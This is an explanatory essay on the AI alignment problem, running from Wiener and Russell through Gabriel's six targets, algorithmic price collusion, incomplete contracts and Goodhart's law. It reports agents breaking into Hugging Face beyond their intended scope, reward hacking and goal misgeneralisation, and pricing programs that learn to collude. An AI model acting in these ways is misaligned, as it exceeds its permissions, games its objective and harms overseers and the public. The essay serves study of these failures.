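# The AI alignment problem, and why poorly defined objectives cause harm even in narrow systems

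## What is the alignment problem?

The AI alignment problem is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people want them to. Thorstad (2026) describes a small failure in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block when it was released. The system instead learned to turn the red block on its end and let go.

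The system worked properly and scored well on the measure the researchers had chosen, but that measure left out what they wanted. An *objective* is whatever people build or train a system to achieve, such as a score, a target or an instruction. A *proxy* is a measurable substitute for what people care about. Height was a proxy for stacking here, and clicks are often a proxy for a reader's satisfaction. A stated objective is *misspecified* when it differs from what the people who chose it want, in a way that affects the system's behaviour. *Alignment* is the match between the goals a system pursues and the goals that some person or group intends it to pursue.

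Research on the alignment problem grew out of worries about hypothetical machines far more capable than people. Yet *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes the standard instance as one where somebody has defined a system's objective poorly or incompletely. That can happen with a machine of any power, including one with a single task, like the Lego system.

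### From the bottle factory to the standard model

The idea predates the term by half a century. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote *Cybernetics*, described it in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener imagined a factory owner who programs a bottle plant for maximum productivity. The plant may make so many unsalable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a military machine that learns its strategy from a war game. If the game's rules for victory do not match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. He compared these cases to tales in which magic grants wishes too literally, such as "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as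 compensation for his son's death.

Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. The condition about interruption matters because a wrong purpose does little damage if somebody notices and stops the machine in time. Wiener gave two reasons why this might not happen. The machine may act faster than people can react, or people may lack the information that would tell them to act, like patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who fall over because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. The factory owner has the second problem, since he could have turned the machine off at any time in the six months but did not know he needed to.

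Wiener also thought a machine could be dangerous without being more intelligent than its makers. He wrote that machines that in no way exceed human intelligence may still outperform people at tasks. His evidence was the draughts programs of the day, which could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training, though they remained clumsy in the endgame.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, turned this worry about particular machines into a criticism of how his field defines its work. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the usual approach the "standard model", in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Under this model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objective.

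Doing the rest means *optimisation*, the search for the actions or settings that score highest on the objective. A route planner searches for the cheapest path to a destination. In supervised learning, developers supply labelled examples (emails marked as spam or not spam, say), and an algorithm looks for a rule that labels new cases with few errors. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error: the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. The system's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its *policy*, and the training aims at a policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

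E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over possible random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. People's wishes enter this formula mainly through the r terms. In the Lego case, r was a height, so the training favoured height.

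There is no formula for a good chatbot answer, so nobody can write down r by hand. Developers instead train a *reward model*. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) summarises the method. People rank a model's outputs, the reward model learns from the rankings, and developers then train the chatbot's policy against it. The reward model's scores are a proxy for human judgments, which are themselves a proxy for whatever the people were trying to judge.

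Russell objects that the standard model takes a sensible account of human rationality and applies it to machines, where it does not fit. People act on their own objectives, but machines get theirs from people, who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly. This does no harm in Go, where winning is all that anyone wants from the game, but Russell argues that elsewhere there is very little chance of getting the objective right. A competent machine can then cause harm simply by pursuing an incomplete objective, even if it has no will of its own. He proposes that machines treat the objective as uncertain and learn about it from human behaviour.

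Thorstad doubts that this reasoning carries over to advanced systems. An objective can easily go wrong if somebody must hard-code it as a simple formula, but current language models understand much of what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. One exchange about a hypothetical is weak evidence, though, and understanding an intention is different from acting on it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, into OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. One agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended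 scope" but continued, reasoning that the task was otherwise impossible and that other agents were doing the same. This falls far short of the catastrophes that Thorstad is arguing against, but it shows that a system can represent what people intended and still do something else.

Russell worries most about *general-purpose* AI, by which he means systems that can quickly learn to do well at any task that people do well. The term is also used more loosely for a model, usually a large language model, that can attempt many kinds of task. A *narrow system* has one task or a small family of them, such as ranking posts or scoring patients. Russell's criticism can still apply to narrow systems, even though a single task should be easier to specify. He considers the standard model safe only where people can specify everything relevant within the machine's *scope of action*. A Go program and a program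 that ranks posts for millions of readers both have a single task, but the Go program's moves affect only the board.

### What it means for a system to be aligned

Researchers began to use the word "alignment" for this subject around 2014, in work on the risks of highly advanced future AI. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016 and describes how it picked up new meanings as it spread into universities and companies. It distinguishes three current meanings. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does its task, others if it does not worsen harmful trends in society, and others, who fear a takeover by machines, if it does not pursue undesirable goals of its own. Work towards one of these aims can set back another. For example, training a model to make fewer false statements makes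 it more reliable, but a researcher who fears takeover may object that it also makes a potentially hostile system more competent.

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a narrower definition, under which an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compares A to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for H. If the assistant buys apples because they believe H likes them, but H prefers oranges, he still counts the assistant as aligned, because they were trying to get H what H wanted. Learning that H prefers oranges would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property "intent alignment."

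Christiano admitted that his definition was extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he thought "what H wants" was even harder to define. He also warned against inferring a system's motives from the objective that shaped it. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans are trying to maximise it.

Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, uses a minimal notion of a goal, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that does not require software to have a mind. A system has a goal when attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. Typically, such a system moves towards certain states from many different starting points and returns to them after a disturbance. Assuming that a chess program wants to capture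 the queen helps people predict its next few moves, so the program has that goal in Dung's sense. Likewise, a program that ranks posts has the goal of promoting those that attract clicks if it keeps moving them to the top, whatever the topic and whoever the reader. Dung adds that these patterns exist in the behaviour whether or not an observer notices them. He concedes that the goals of supervised learning systems may be harder to specify.

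Dung defines the alignment problem as the technical challenge of building AI whose goals conform to what its *designers* want. He calls this definition a stipulation, useful for some purposes but not faithful to every use of the word. It excludes the ethical question of which values, or whose, a system should serve. It also excludes the larger problem of *beneficial AI*, which is to make AI a force for good in the world. Solving the technical problem would not solve this larger one, since designers can have bad aims. LaCroix resists separating the technical and ethical questions so cleanly, on the grounds that one cannot call a system aligned before settling for whom. Still, the separation lets an engineer ask whether a hospital's scoring tool pursues what the hospital intended before anyone has agreed on what hospitals should intend.

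### Four cases

A system can act in ways its designer dislikes without being misaligned. Dung's example is a rudimentary chess program that loses to mediocre opponents, although its designer wants strong play. The program has the right goal, since its moves make most sense as attempts to win, but it lacks capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from AI, calls similar failures mistakes. Its example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and causes a blackout because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Better information would have prevented the blackout without any change to the agent's goal. The distinction is less clear for very weak systems. If a chess program played almost at random, its moves would give nobody grounds for attributing any goal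 to it.

A system that faithfully serves a malicious owner who also designed it is aligned in Dung's sense, and harmful because of it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that deliberate misuse depends on a fair degree of alignment, because nobody can carry out a plan with a tool that does not reliably follow their aims. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets a company's model to help with an attack. When the user is not the designer, as in this case, whether the model counts as aligned depends on whose aims are used as the standard. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave this open by writing "designers/users" in their own definition.

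A system can also behave well only because something prevents it from behaving badly. Dung compares this to a person who does what you want because you have leverage over them. This isn't alignment, since the good behavior may end when the leverage does. Dung follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in using the term *control problem* for the task of making powerful AI behave acceptably by any means. Alignment is one way to solve it, and restricting and monitoring the system is another. Christiano makes the same distinction, and doesn't count techniques like locking the AI in a very secure box as alignment. Constraints may work just as well as alignment for the people a system affects on a given day, but a company that relies on them has to keep them working for as long as the system runs.

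The remaining case is misalignment proper, in which a system is good at pursuing the wrong target. The Lego system and Wiener's bottle plant are both examples. Greater skill would have fixed the chess program's problem, but it makes this kind of failure worse.

To show that a real system is misaligned, we need to know what its designers intended before they saw the results. Großmann points out that if people work out the intention only afterward, they can describe almost any harm as unintended, and "misalignment" becomes a name for whatever went wrong. He imagines an AI that invents the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If Transformers later did great damage, judging by outcomes would make that AI misaligned in hindsight, although it did just what its makers wanted. The Lego case is clearly misalignment because the researchers wanted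 a stack before training began. The question can be hard to settle for a deployed product whose owners never wrote down what they wanted beyond a metric.

Definitions also differ over how much a system must know. Shah and colleagues reserve "misalignment" for cases where an AI *knowingly* causes harm against its developer's intent, though they use "knowingly" loosely enough to include a bias that a model has absorbed like an instinct. Dung considers only which goal best explains the behaviour, so this definition is easier to apply to a ranking program. Any definition based on goals also counts trivial mismatches as misalignment. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned, strictly speaking, but no cause for concern. Alignment comes in degrees, and finding that a system is misaligned means little until we know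 what effects the mismatch has.

### The stated objective and the learned goal

A system can end up pursuing the wrong objective in two ways. People may state the wrong objective, as the Lego researchers did, or they may state the right one but the system may learn to pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls the exploitation of a flawed objective *specification gaming*, or *reward hacking*, and uses *goal misgeneralisation* for the competent pursuit of an undesired goal despite a correct specification. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, expresses the two problems as the questions "did we tell it the right thing to do?" and "is it even trying to do the right thing?" Many researchers use the terms outer and inner alignment for roughly the same division.

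In the second failure, the system learns a different goal even though the reward was right and training went well. A reward is a signal that adjusts the policy during training, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe how, on one account of reinforcement learning, it can do this without ever becoming the system's own goal. Training selects for behaviour that earned reward in the situations that came up. If two goals would have led to the same behaviour in all of those situations, the reward does not favour either one. For example, an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys came to pursue the keys as well, and the difference showed only once keys were plentiful.

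In principle, one can tell the two failures apart by the score. The Lego system scored well on the objective its designers had written, but they disliked the result, so the fix is to write a better objective. A system with a wrongly learned goal scores well in training but badly on the same objective in new conditions, while still acting skilfully. Rewriting a reward that was already correct will not help, though training in more varied situations might. Real systems can have both faults at once, and some problems fit neither description well. Šekrst's summary of a well-known list of safety problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues includes the case where the objective is right but checking it takes too many resources to do often, so the system learns from whatever its supervisors have time to check.

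## Whose goals should an AI system serve, and which of them?

People can disagree about whose goals an objective should match, and even one person can have several goals that conflict.

### One request, six targets

Suppose a woman owns a flat and tells a letting program to get her the highest rent it can. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six targets that a system could aim at, and her program might act differently under each, even though it works only for her and has one task.

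Suppose a landlord tells an AI system to let her flat to whoever offers the most rent. If it follows her *instructions*, it may accept £3,000 a month from somebody with no income for a flat worth half that, because nobody offered more. If it follows her *intentions*, it looks for the highest rent that a tenant will actually pay. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, thinks researchers are right to work on closing the gap between instructions and intentions, but that this isn't enough, since people's intentions can also be misinformed or harmful.

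The program could instead follow her *revealed preferences*, the ones her behaviour shows. If she has always turned down applicants with children, even when they offered more, the program would drop families from the list without being told to. Gabriel objects that people sometimes prefer things that harm them, that some preferences are about how others should live, and that people with few opportunities may learn to want very little. Preferences are also hard to infer from behaviour, because different preferences can explain the same choices. The owner may dislike children, or she may worry about a neighbour who complains about noise.

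Her *informed preferences* are what she would want if she reasoned well and knew the facts. Suppose the flat would stand empty for two months at £1,500 a month but would let at once for £1,400. The higher rent would bring in £15,000 in the first year and the lower one £16,800, so she would choose the lower rent if she knew this. But knowing more might not change her mind about families. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a person can be fully informed, reason perfectly about means, and still have any aim at all.

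A program that served her *interests* would do what is objectively best for her. If chasing late payments is ruining her health, it might pick a steady tenant at £1,300, even though she would never do so herself. Gabriel finds this target attractive because most people roughly agree on the main parts of well-being, such as health, security and relationships. But stealing can be in someone's interest even though they have no right to do it.

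The last target is *values*, meaning that the program does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. It would consider the families regardless of how the owner felt about them. Gabriel prefers this target partly because a moral principle can combine the other targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, would let the program follow the owner's wishes unless they harmed someone else. People would still have to decide which principles to use and who gets to choose them.

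The method used to build an AI system may favour some values over others. Gabriel therefore doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can build the machine first and load the values later. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it naturally fits utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one producing the most happiness overall. A right, by contrast, forbids certain acts however much good they would do in total. If the letting program loses £50 of reward each time it rejects a family, it will still reject one whenever doing so earns more than £50. A hard rule would avoid this, but someone would have to define in advance what counts as breaking it.

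In practice, researchers mostly work with preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 highly cited papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They drew their sample from papers citing four well-known works, one of which has "human preferences" in its title and two of which describe training language models on human feedback. This probably overstates how dominant preferences are in the field as a whole.

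### Whose goals count

The first five targets all belong to the owner of the flat, and the applicants matter only as far as she happens to care about them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report to which Gabriel contributed, proposes counting four parties: the AI agent, its user, its developer and society. It calls an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours

- the agent over the user or over society,
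- the user over society,
- the developer over the user or over society, or
- society over the user, for example by restricting people's freedom too much for the sake of national security.

It adds two cases in which nobody gains, one where the system harms the user and one where it harms society. That makes eight ways to fail, and avoiding all of them is necessary for alignment but may not be enough.

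The word "disproportionately" matters here because a letting program is supposed to take its owner's side, as an estate agent would, and we can't tell from the list how far it may go. According to the report, what is proportionate depends on principles that society has chosen fairly.

One of the eight failures, the developer gaining at the user's expense, is easy to miss if we picture only a person and a machine. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a company running an assistant that people rely on for months owes them loyalty, care, good faith and candour, as a trustee does a beneficiary. On this view, a company can wrong its users without harming them. For example, it may have a conflict of loyalty if it tunes an assistant to keep people talking because that is profitable. But these duties protect only users, so a letting program could fully serve its owner's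 interests and still treat every applicant badly.

### Pricing algorithms

Software that sets prices is a good test of this because it has one narrow task, its owner is its user, and the people who pay are outsiders. Competition normally keeps prices down because a firm that charges more loses customers. Suppose two petrol stations each earn £1,000 a day when both charge a high price and £400 when both charge a low one, and a station that undercuts the other earns £1,500 that day. If the rival responds with three days of low prices, the station that cut first earns £2,700 over the four days, instead of the £4,000 it would have earned by keeping its price high. So both can keep prices high as long as each expects the other to punish a cut. Economists call this collusion, and competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements to do it.

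Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether programs could learn such a scheme on their own. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every pair of a state s, which here means the firms' recent prices, and an action a, the price to charge next. The entry estimates how much profit will follow, now and later, from charging a in state s. After each round the program updates the entry it has just used:

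new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the program just earned, s′ is the state that came next, and the last term is the highest entry for that state, discounted by γ. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much one round changes the estimate. Because of the last term, a price cut can earn a lot today and still end up with a low entry if it tends to lead to a price war. A program usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries one at random.

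The baseline market had two identical firms, each with its own pricing program. The programs couldn't communicate, started with no information about the market, and had no instructions to collude. The economists ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions, each lasting until the programs' behaviour settled. The programs typically arrived at prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but substantially above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with a temporary price cut of its own, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Collusion decreased with three or four firms but remained substantial.

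Calvano and colleagues examined their programs' strategies as well as the prices, so they could show that the programs were responding to each other in ways that made high prices profitable. High prices alone would not have shown this. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, learning programs also kept prices up, but the effect was even larger for programs with no memory of past actions, which couldn't punish a rival for cutting its price. Those programs may have failed to learn how to compete.

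The experiment's main weakness is how long the learning took. It typically required hundreds of thousands of rounds, and at one price change a day, 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years. Prices started to rise much earlier, and software can change prices far more often than daily, but the economists leave the question of time scale open.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden pricing changes of the kind the software would produce, and found most of them around the time it arrived. Because stations that adopted the software may differ from the rest in other ways, they used adoption decisions at a chain's headquarters to help separate the software's effect from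 a station's own reasons for adopting it.

Margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted. The increase in those markets was 30%, according to the Marketing Science Institute's notice of a talk by Daniel Ershov, who co-wrote the study (MSI, 2024). A margin of 10 cents a litre would then become 13 cents, so the pump price would rise by a much smaller percentage.

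The comparison with local monopolies is the strongest evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations judge what drivers would pay, stations with no rivals should have benefited too. But the study could not examine the software itself, and it doesn't show that the programs learned to punish price cuts as they did in the simulations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a shorter article about the same research, also discusses how a software supplier can act as a hub for collusion among the firms that use its product.

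A pricing program that raises its owner's profit, however it does so, is aligned with that owner. It can satisfy the owner's instructions, intentions, preferences and financial interests, and of Gabriel's six targets only values would provide a reason to stop it. Among the four parties, the program favours its user over society, so making it serve its owner more faithfully would not help drivers.

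### Großmann's case against a single target

Großmann thinks difficulties like these undermine the whole project of aligning AI with human intentions or values. He still regards alignment as a useful way to control risk, but argues that it has no unique target and would not be enough even if it had one.

He gives three reasons why there is no single target. People disagree about what they want from AI, even in tasks that look technical. When researchers removed bias from a language system, for example, they broke the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", which meant deciding that one was a stereotype and the other part of the word's meaning. It is also hard to find out what people want, and hard to predict what an action will lead to. An AI might help a drug company with a protein interaction that seems harmless, and a new pathogen might later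 rely on a closely related one.

Finally, the goals that AI should serve change over time, and AI may help change them. Großmann calls this *performative target shift*. If people who use AI every day become more comfortable with machines acting on their own, they will judge later systems by standards that earlier systems helped create.

These arguments work well against "human values" as a specification, but less well against a target for a narrow system. Großmann accepts that people can sometimes state such a target explicitly, for instance by restricting an agent to a list of approved actions. A city could accept his argument and still bar programs that screen rental applicants from considering whether an applicant has children, then check whether the programs comply.

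But a system can only be judged misaligned against a goal that was set beforehand. Großmann warns against inferring misalignment from a bad outcome, much as negligence law judges an act by what people could have known at the time. A rise in petrol margins therefore does not by itself show that the software was misaligned. The software did well if the goal was maximum profit, and it might have failed a rule that programs must not punish price cuts, but only if somebody had adopted that rule beforehand.

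On sufficiency, he argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be an aligned group. He cites several experiments from 2026. In one by De Marzo and colleagues, each agent had a default position on some question and counted as aligned if it kept that position, but pressure to conform could drive a whole population to the opposite view. Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of agents, all built from models trained to follow the ethical principles Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The organisations did better on business goals but worse on ethics.

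Großmann admits that none of these studies established that the individual agents started out perfectly aligned. The studies therefore show only that training agents well individually doesn't reliably produce good groups. That isn't enough to support his general claim, but it is a practical reason to test systems together.

The pricing case only partly supports his view. In the opinion experiment, the group reached a position that went against its members' own defaults. When pricing programs collude, however, their owners get what they want, both individually and as a group, and the harm falls on people whose goals no program was serving. Testing the programs together could reveal the collusion, but someone would still have to decide that harm to drivers matters.

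### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, accept that people will go on disagreeing about values and propose aligning AI with the principles that a fair process would produce. They reject two popular alternatives, aligning AI with human intentions and making it helpful, honest and harmless, because both give too little guidance when several parties are involved. For example, a letting program that is as helpful as possible to the owner may harm an applicant, and the helpful, honest and harmless standard doesn't settle whose interests should give way. They also think both approaches rest on the wrong kind of justification, since neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's actions to the people it affects.

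In a 2020 paper, Gabriel looks for a process instead of the correct moral theory, because even if somebody found that theory, they probably couldn't convince everyone else of it by evidence and argument. Building it into powerful machines would therefore mean imposing it on people. He considers three procedures.

One approach Gabriel considers is to look for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons. His main candidate is human rights. Rights not to suffer violence have wide support but leave most questions open, such as what to charge for petrol. Rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness. Companies had written more of the guidelines than any other group, and Africa, South and Central America and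 Central Asia had little part in writing them.

Another procedure is the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, which asks what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested a version of it in five studies with 2,508 people. Participants who didn't know their own position more often chose principles that prioritized the worst-off, and more often still endorsed their choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk did. The studies show that the veil changes what people choose, but judging its results to be fair depends on accepting the veil as a test of fairness.

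The third approach is to add up people's views, as in a vote, but a vote may not produce a clear winner. Suppose a third of people rank three rules in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever rule is chosen, two thirds would prefer another.

Großmann replies that a fair process is more plausible than a single correct set of values, but that it only replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. He is right that a problem remains, because the three procedures could produce different rules, and someone has to choose between them before any fair process has begun. The change may still help, because people who disagree about how to live can often agree on a procedure, as voters do when they accept an election that their side has lost.

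A fair process also has to produce rules that settle actual cases. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites recent findings that the stated principles conflict, or give no reason to prefer one answer to another, in a substantial portion of the preference data that developers use to train models. Someone then has to interpret the principles. Similarly, a law against competitors agreeing on prices may come from a process that everyone accepts, but it doesn't clearly cover two programs that have each learned to punish the other's price cuts.

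Some philosophers put less weight on choosing principles beforehand. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* proposes making AI answerable to the people its decisions affect, much as public health officials and car designers are. These professionals are unelected, but they work under indirect democratic oversight and can give reasons that others may challenge. If an AI system sets petrol prices, for example, a regulator might have the power to demand an explanation from the petrol station chain and order a change.

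### Is there one alignment problem?

So far, "alignment" has covered a program that misinterprets what its owner wants, a company that exploits its users, and software that serves its owner but harms the public. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, complains that the term "the alignment problem" merges at least six separate problems: preventing a takeover by AI agents, making AI reasoning intelligible, getting systems to do tasks as specified, protecting human agency, teaching machines what people value, and ensuring good long-term outcomes for society. Anyone who treats one of these as central is assuming a lot about how it relates to the others. In the dispute over whether making models more reliable counts as alignment work, for example, Grietzer thinks both sides should say how they expect reliability to affect the risk of takeover.

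The petrol stations show why merging Grietzer's problems matters. Software that raises margins does what it was specified to do, so it succeeds on one problem and fails on another, and calling it "aligned" or "misaligned" hides one of these results. The remedies also differ. Engineers can make a program follow its specification, but only a competition authority or a legislature can decide that the specification was unacceptable. An article in The Conversation makes the political objection more bluntly, arguing that treating alignment as a technical problem lets technologists decide which risks and values count, when public debate and democratic institutions should decide.

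Gabriel and Keeling could accept most of that, since they also want principles to come from a process that can be justified to the people affected. Christiano uses a narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. This avoids the confusion by leaving out the political questions, but it also means that a pricing program that overcharges drivers on its owner's behalf is aligned.

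## Why do written objectives leave out things people care about?

Even when everyone agrees whose wishes count, a written objective usually states only a small part of those wishes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office cleaning robot whose designer wants it to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because that is quicker than going round it. The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change that pursuing the objective causes to something the objective does not mention.

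If a robot might break a vase while doing its task, the designer can add a penalty for that, but only after thinking of the vase. The robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident. Amodei and colleagues point out that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the robot may do serious damage to finish slightly faster. They expect side effects to be bad on average because people have often already arranged their surroundings the way they like them.

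### How things get left out

Written objectives leave out some situations because nobody thought of them. In an example from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019), a robot learns its route in an empty room, and a vase appears there later. The designers might have written a rule about vases if they had thought for longer, but doing so costs money, and they have to stop at some point.

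Other things are hard to measure. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tried to write down what a self-driving car should achieve and had trouble measuring passengers' experience. Passengers could rate every ride, but people report their own experience unreliably and might tire of being asked. Obeying the law was no easier to measure, since penalties include fines, lost time and occasionally prison, and there is no obvious way to convert between them. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything into money. The US Department of Transportation already does this for small reductions in the risk of death, which it valued at a rate of $11.6 million per life saved in 2020.

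People also have *tacit* knowledge, which they use without being able to state it. They can often tell which of two car journeys was better even if they couldn't give either a score. Suppose a designer rewards a car for the share of the route it completes. One car always stops exactly halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 50%, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer the car that cancels. Most commuters would too, though few would have thought to say so beforehand.

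Finally, designers make mistakes. They may penalise both collisions and repair bills, which counts damage to the car twice. Or they may reward progress but forget to subtract that reward when the car turns round, so that it gets more reward by driving in circles than by arriving.

### What a contract doesn't say

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in contracts for decades. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would state what a worker earns for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, match the reasons for gaps in contracts to the reasons for gaps in rewards. In both cases, the reasons include failures of foresight, the cost of drafting, and terms that nobody can check or put into practice. The parties also leave some gaps deliberately, because they expect to know more later and plan to fill them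 then.

Now suppose a company hires a person to carry the boxes, pays her for each one, and says nothing about vases. If a vase is in her way, she walks around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that she does this because her contract has an implied term against breaking things, which comes from law and shared norms, in addition to its written terms. If she ignores that term, she may have to pay for the vase, lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed.

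A robot that optimises only its written objective gets the same reward for moving a box whether or not it breaks a vase on the way, even if it can predict that people would mind.

Adding a list of norms to the objective wouldn't solve the problem either, because which norms apply depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients need urgently, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count the condemnation as a reason against them. They propose this as a research agenda and don't claim to know how to build such a machine.

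A result from contract theory shows how much employers rely on motives they don't pay for. When only part of a job is easy to measure, an employer may do better by weakening the incentive for that part. If the carrier earns less per box, she has less reason to rush, and her pride in careful work has more influence on how she works. If the robot is rewarded only for boxes, halving the reward for each one would change nothing, because the policy that scored highest before would still score highest.

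### Rewarding A while hoping for B

People don't always fill the gaps so well. The management scholar Steven Kerr gives examples in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), an update of his 1975 article. One insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who were paid too little complained, but those paid too much usually kept quiet, so new employees soon learned the office rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!"

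Shared norms protect an employer only if they favour what the employer wants. The staff knew the norms of honest work as well as the box-carrier in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example does, but their job also had an implied term, which came from colleagues who had worked out what the company counted.

Kerr also reports that Broward County, Florida, paid psychiatrists $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of the 598 cases begun and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. The fees rewarded that finding, but they may not explain how common it was, since people may bring mostly clear cases.

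Kerr blames such schemes partly on managers' fascination with simple, "objective" measures, and partly on some parts of a job being easier to see than others. Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but reward publications, which are easier to count. He also blames hypocrisy, since an organisation may deny wanting the behaviour it rewards while being content to get it. It can be reasonable to suspect the same when a company says its software had the wrong objective.

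*On the folly of hoping for A*, a 2008 reply, objects to the lesson many readers drew from Kerr. It complains that management research had come to treat measurement and pay as enough to secure the behaviour a company wants, and had stopped examining the company's other means of influence. Kerr acknowledges that some people do good work without formal reward, but he calls their employer only a "fortunate bystander". Developers can't expect the same of a system that has learned only from its reward.

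### Goodhart's law

Kerr's managers chose poor measures, but a measure that has worked well for years can also fail once people rely on it. Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, made this point at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, when discussing the new policy of setting targets for the money supply. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he suggested that statistical regularities tend to collapse when used for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that the oil shock and inflation of the 1970s would have disturbed many economic relationships anyway, but that the worst breakdowns seemed to involve the chosen targets.

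*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. The simplest is *regressional*. An imperfect measure equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for error. Suppose a hiring program ranks applicants by a test score that is the sum of ability and luck. Ability averages 100, luck averages zero, and the two are independent, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Applicants who score 130 will have an average ability of 115, because on average half of their extra 30 points comes from luck.

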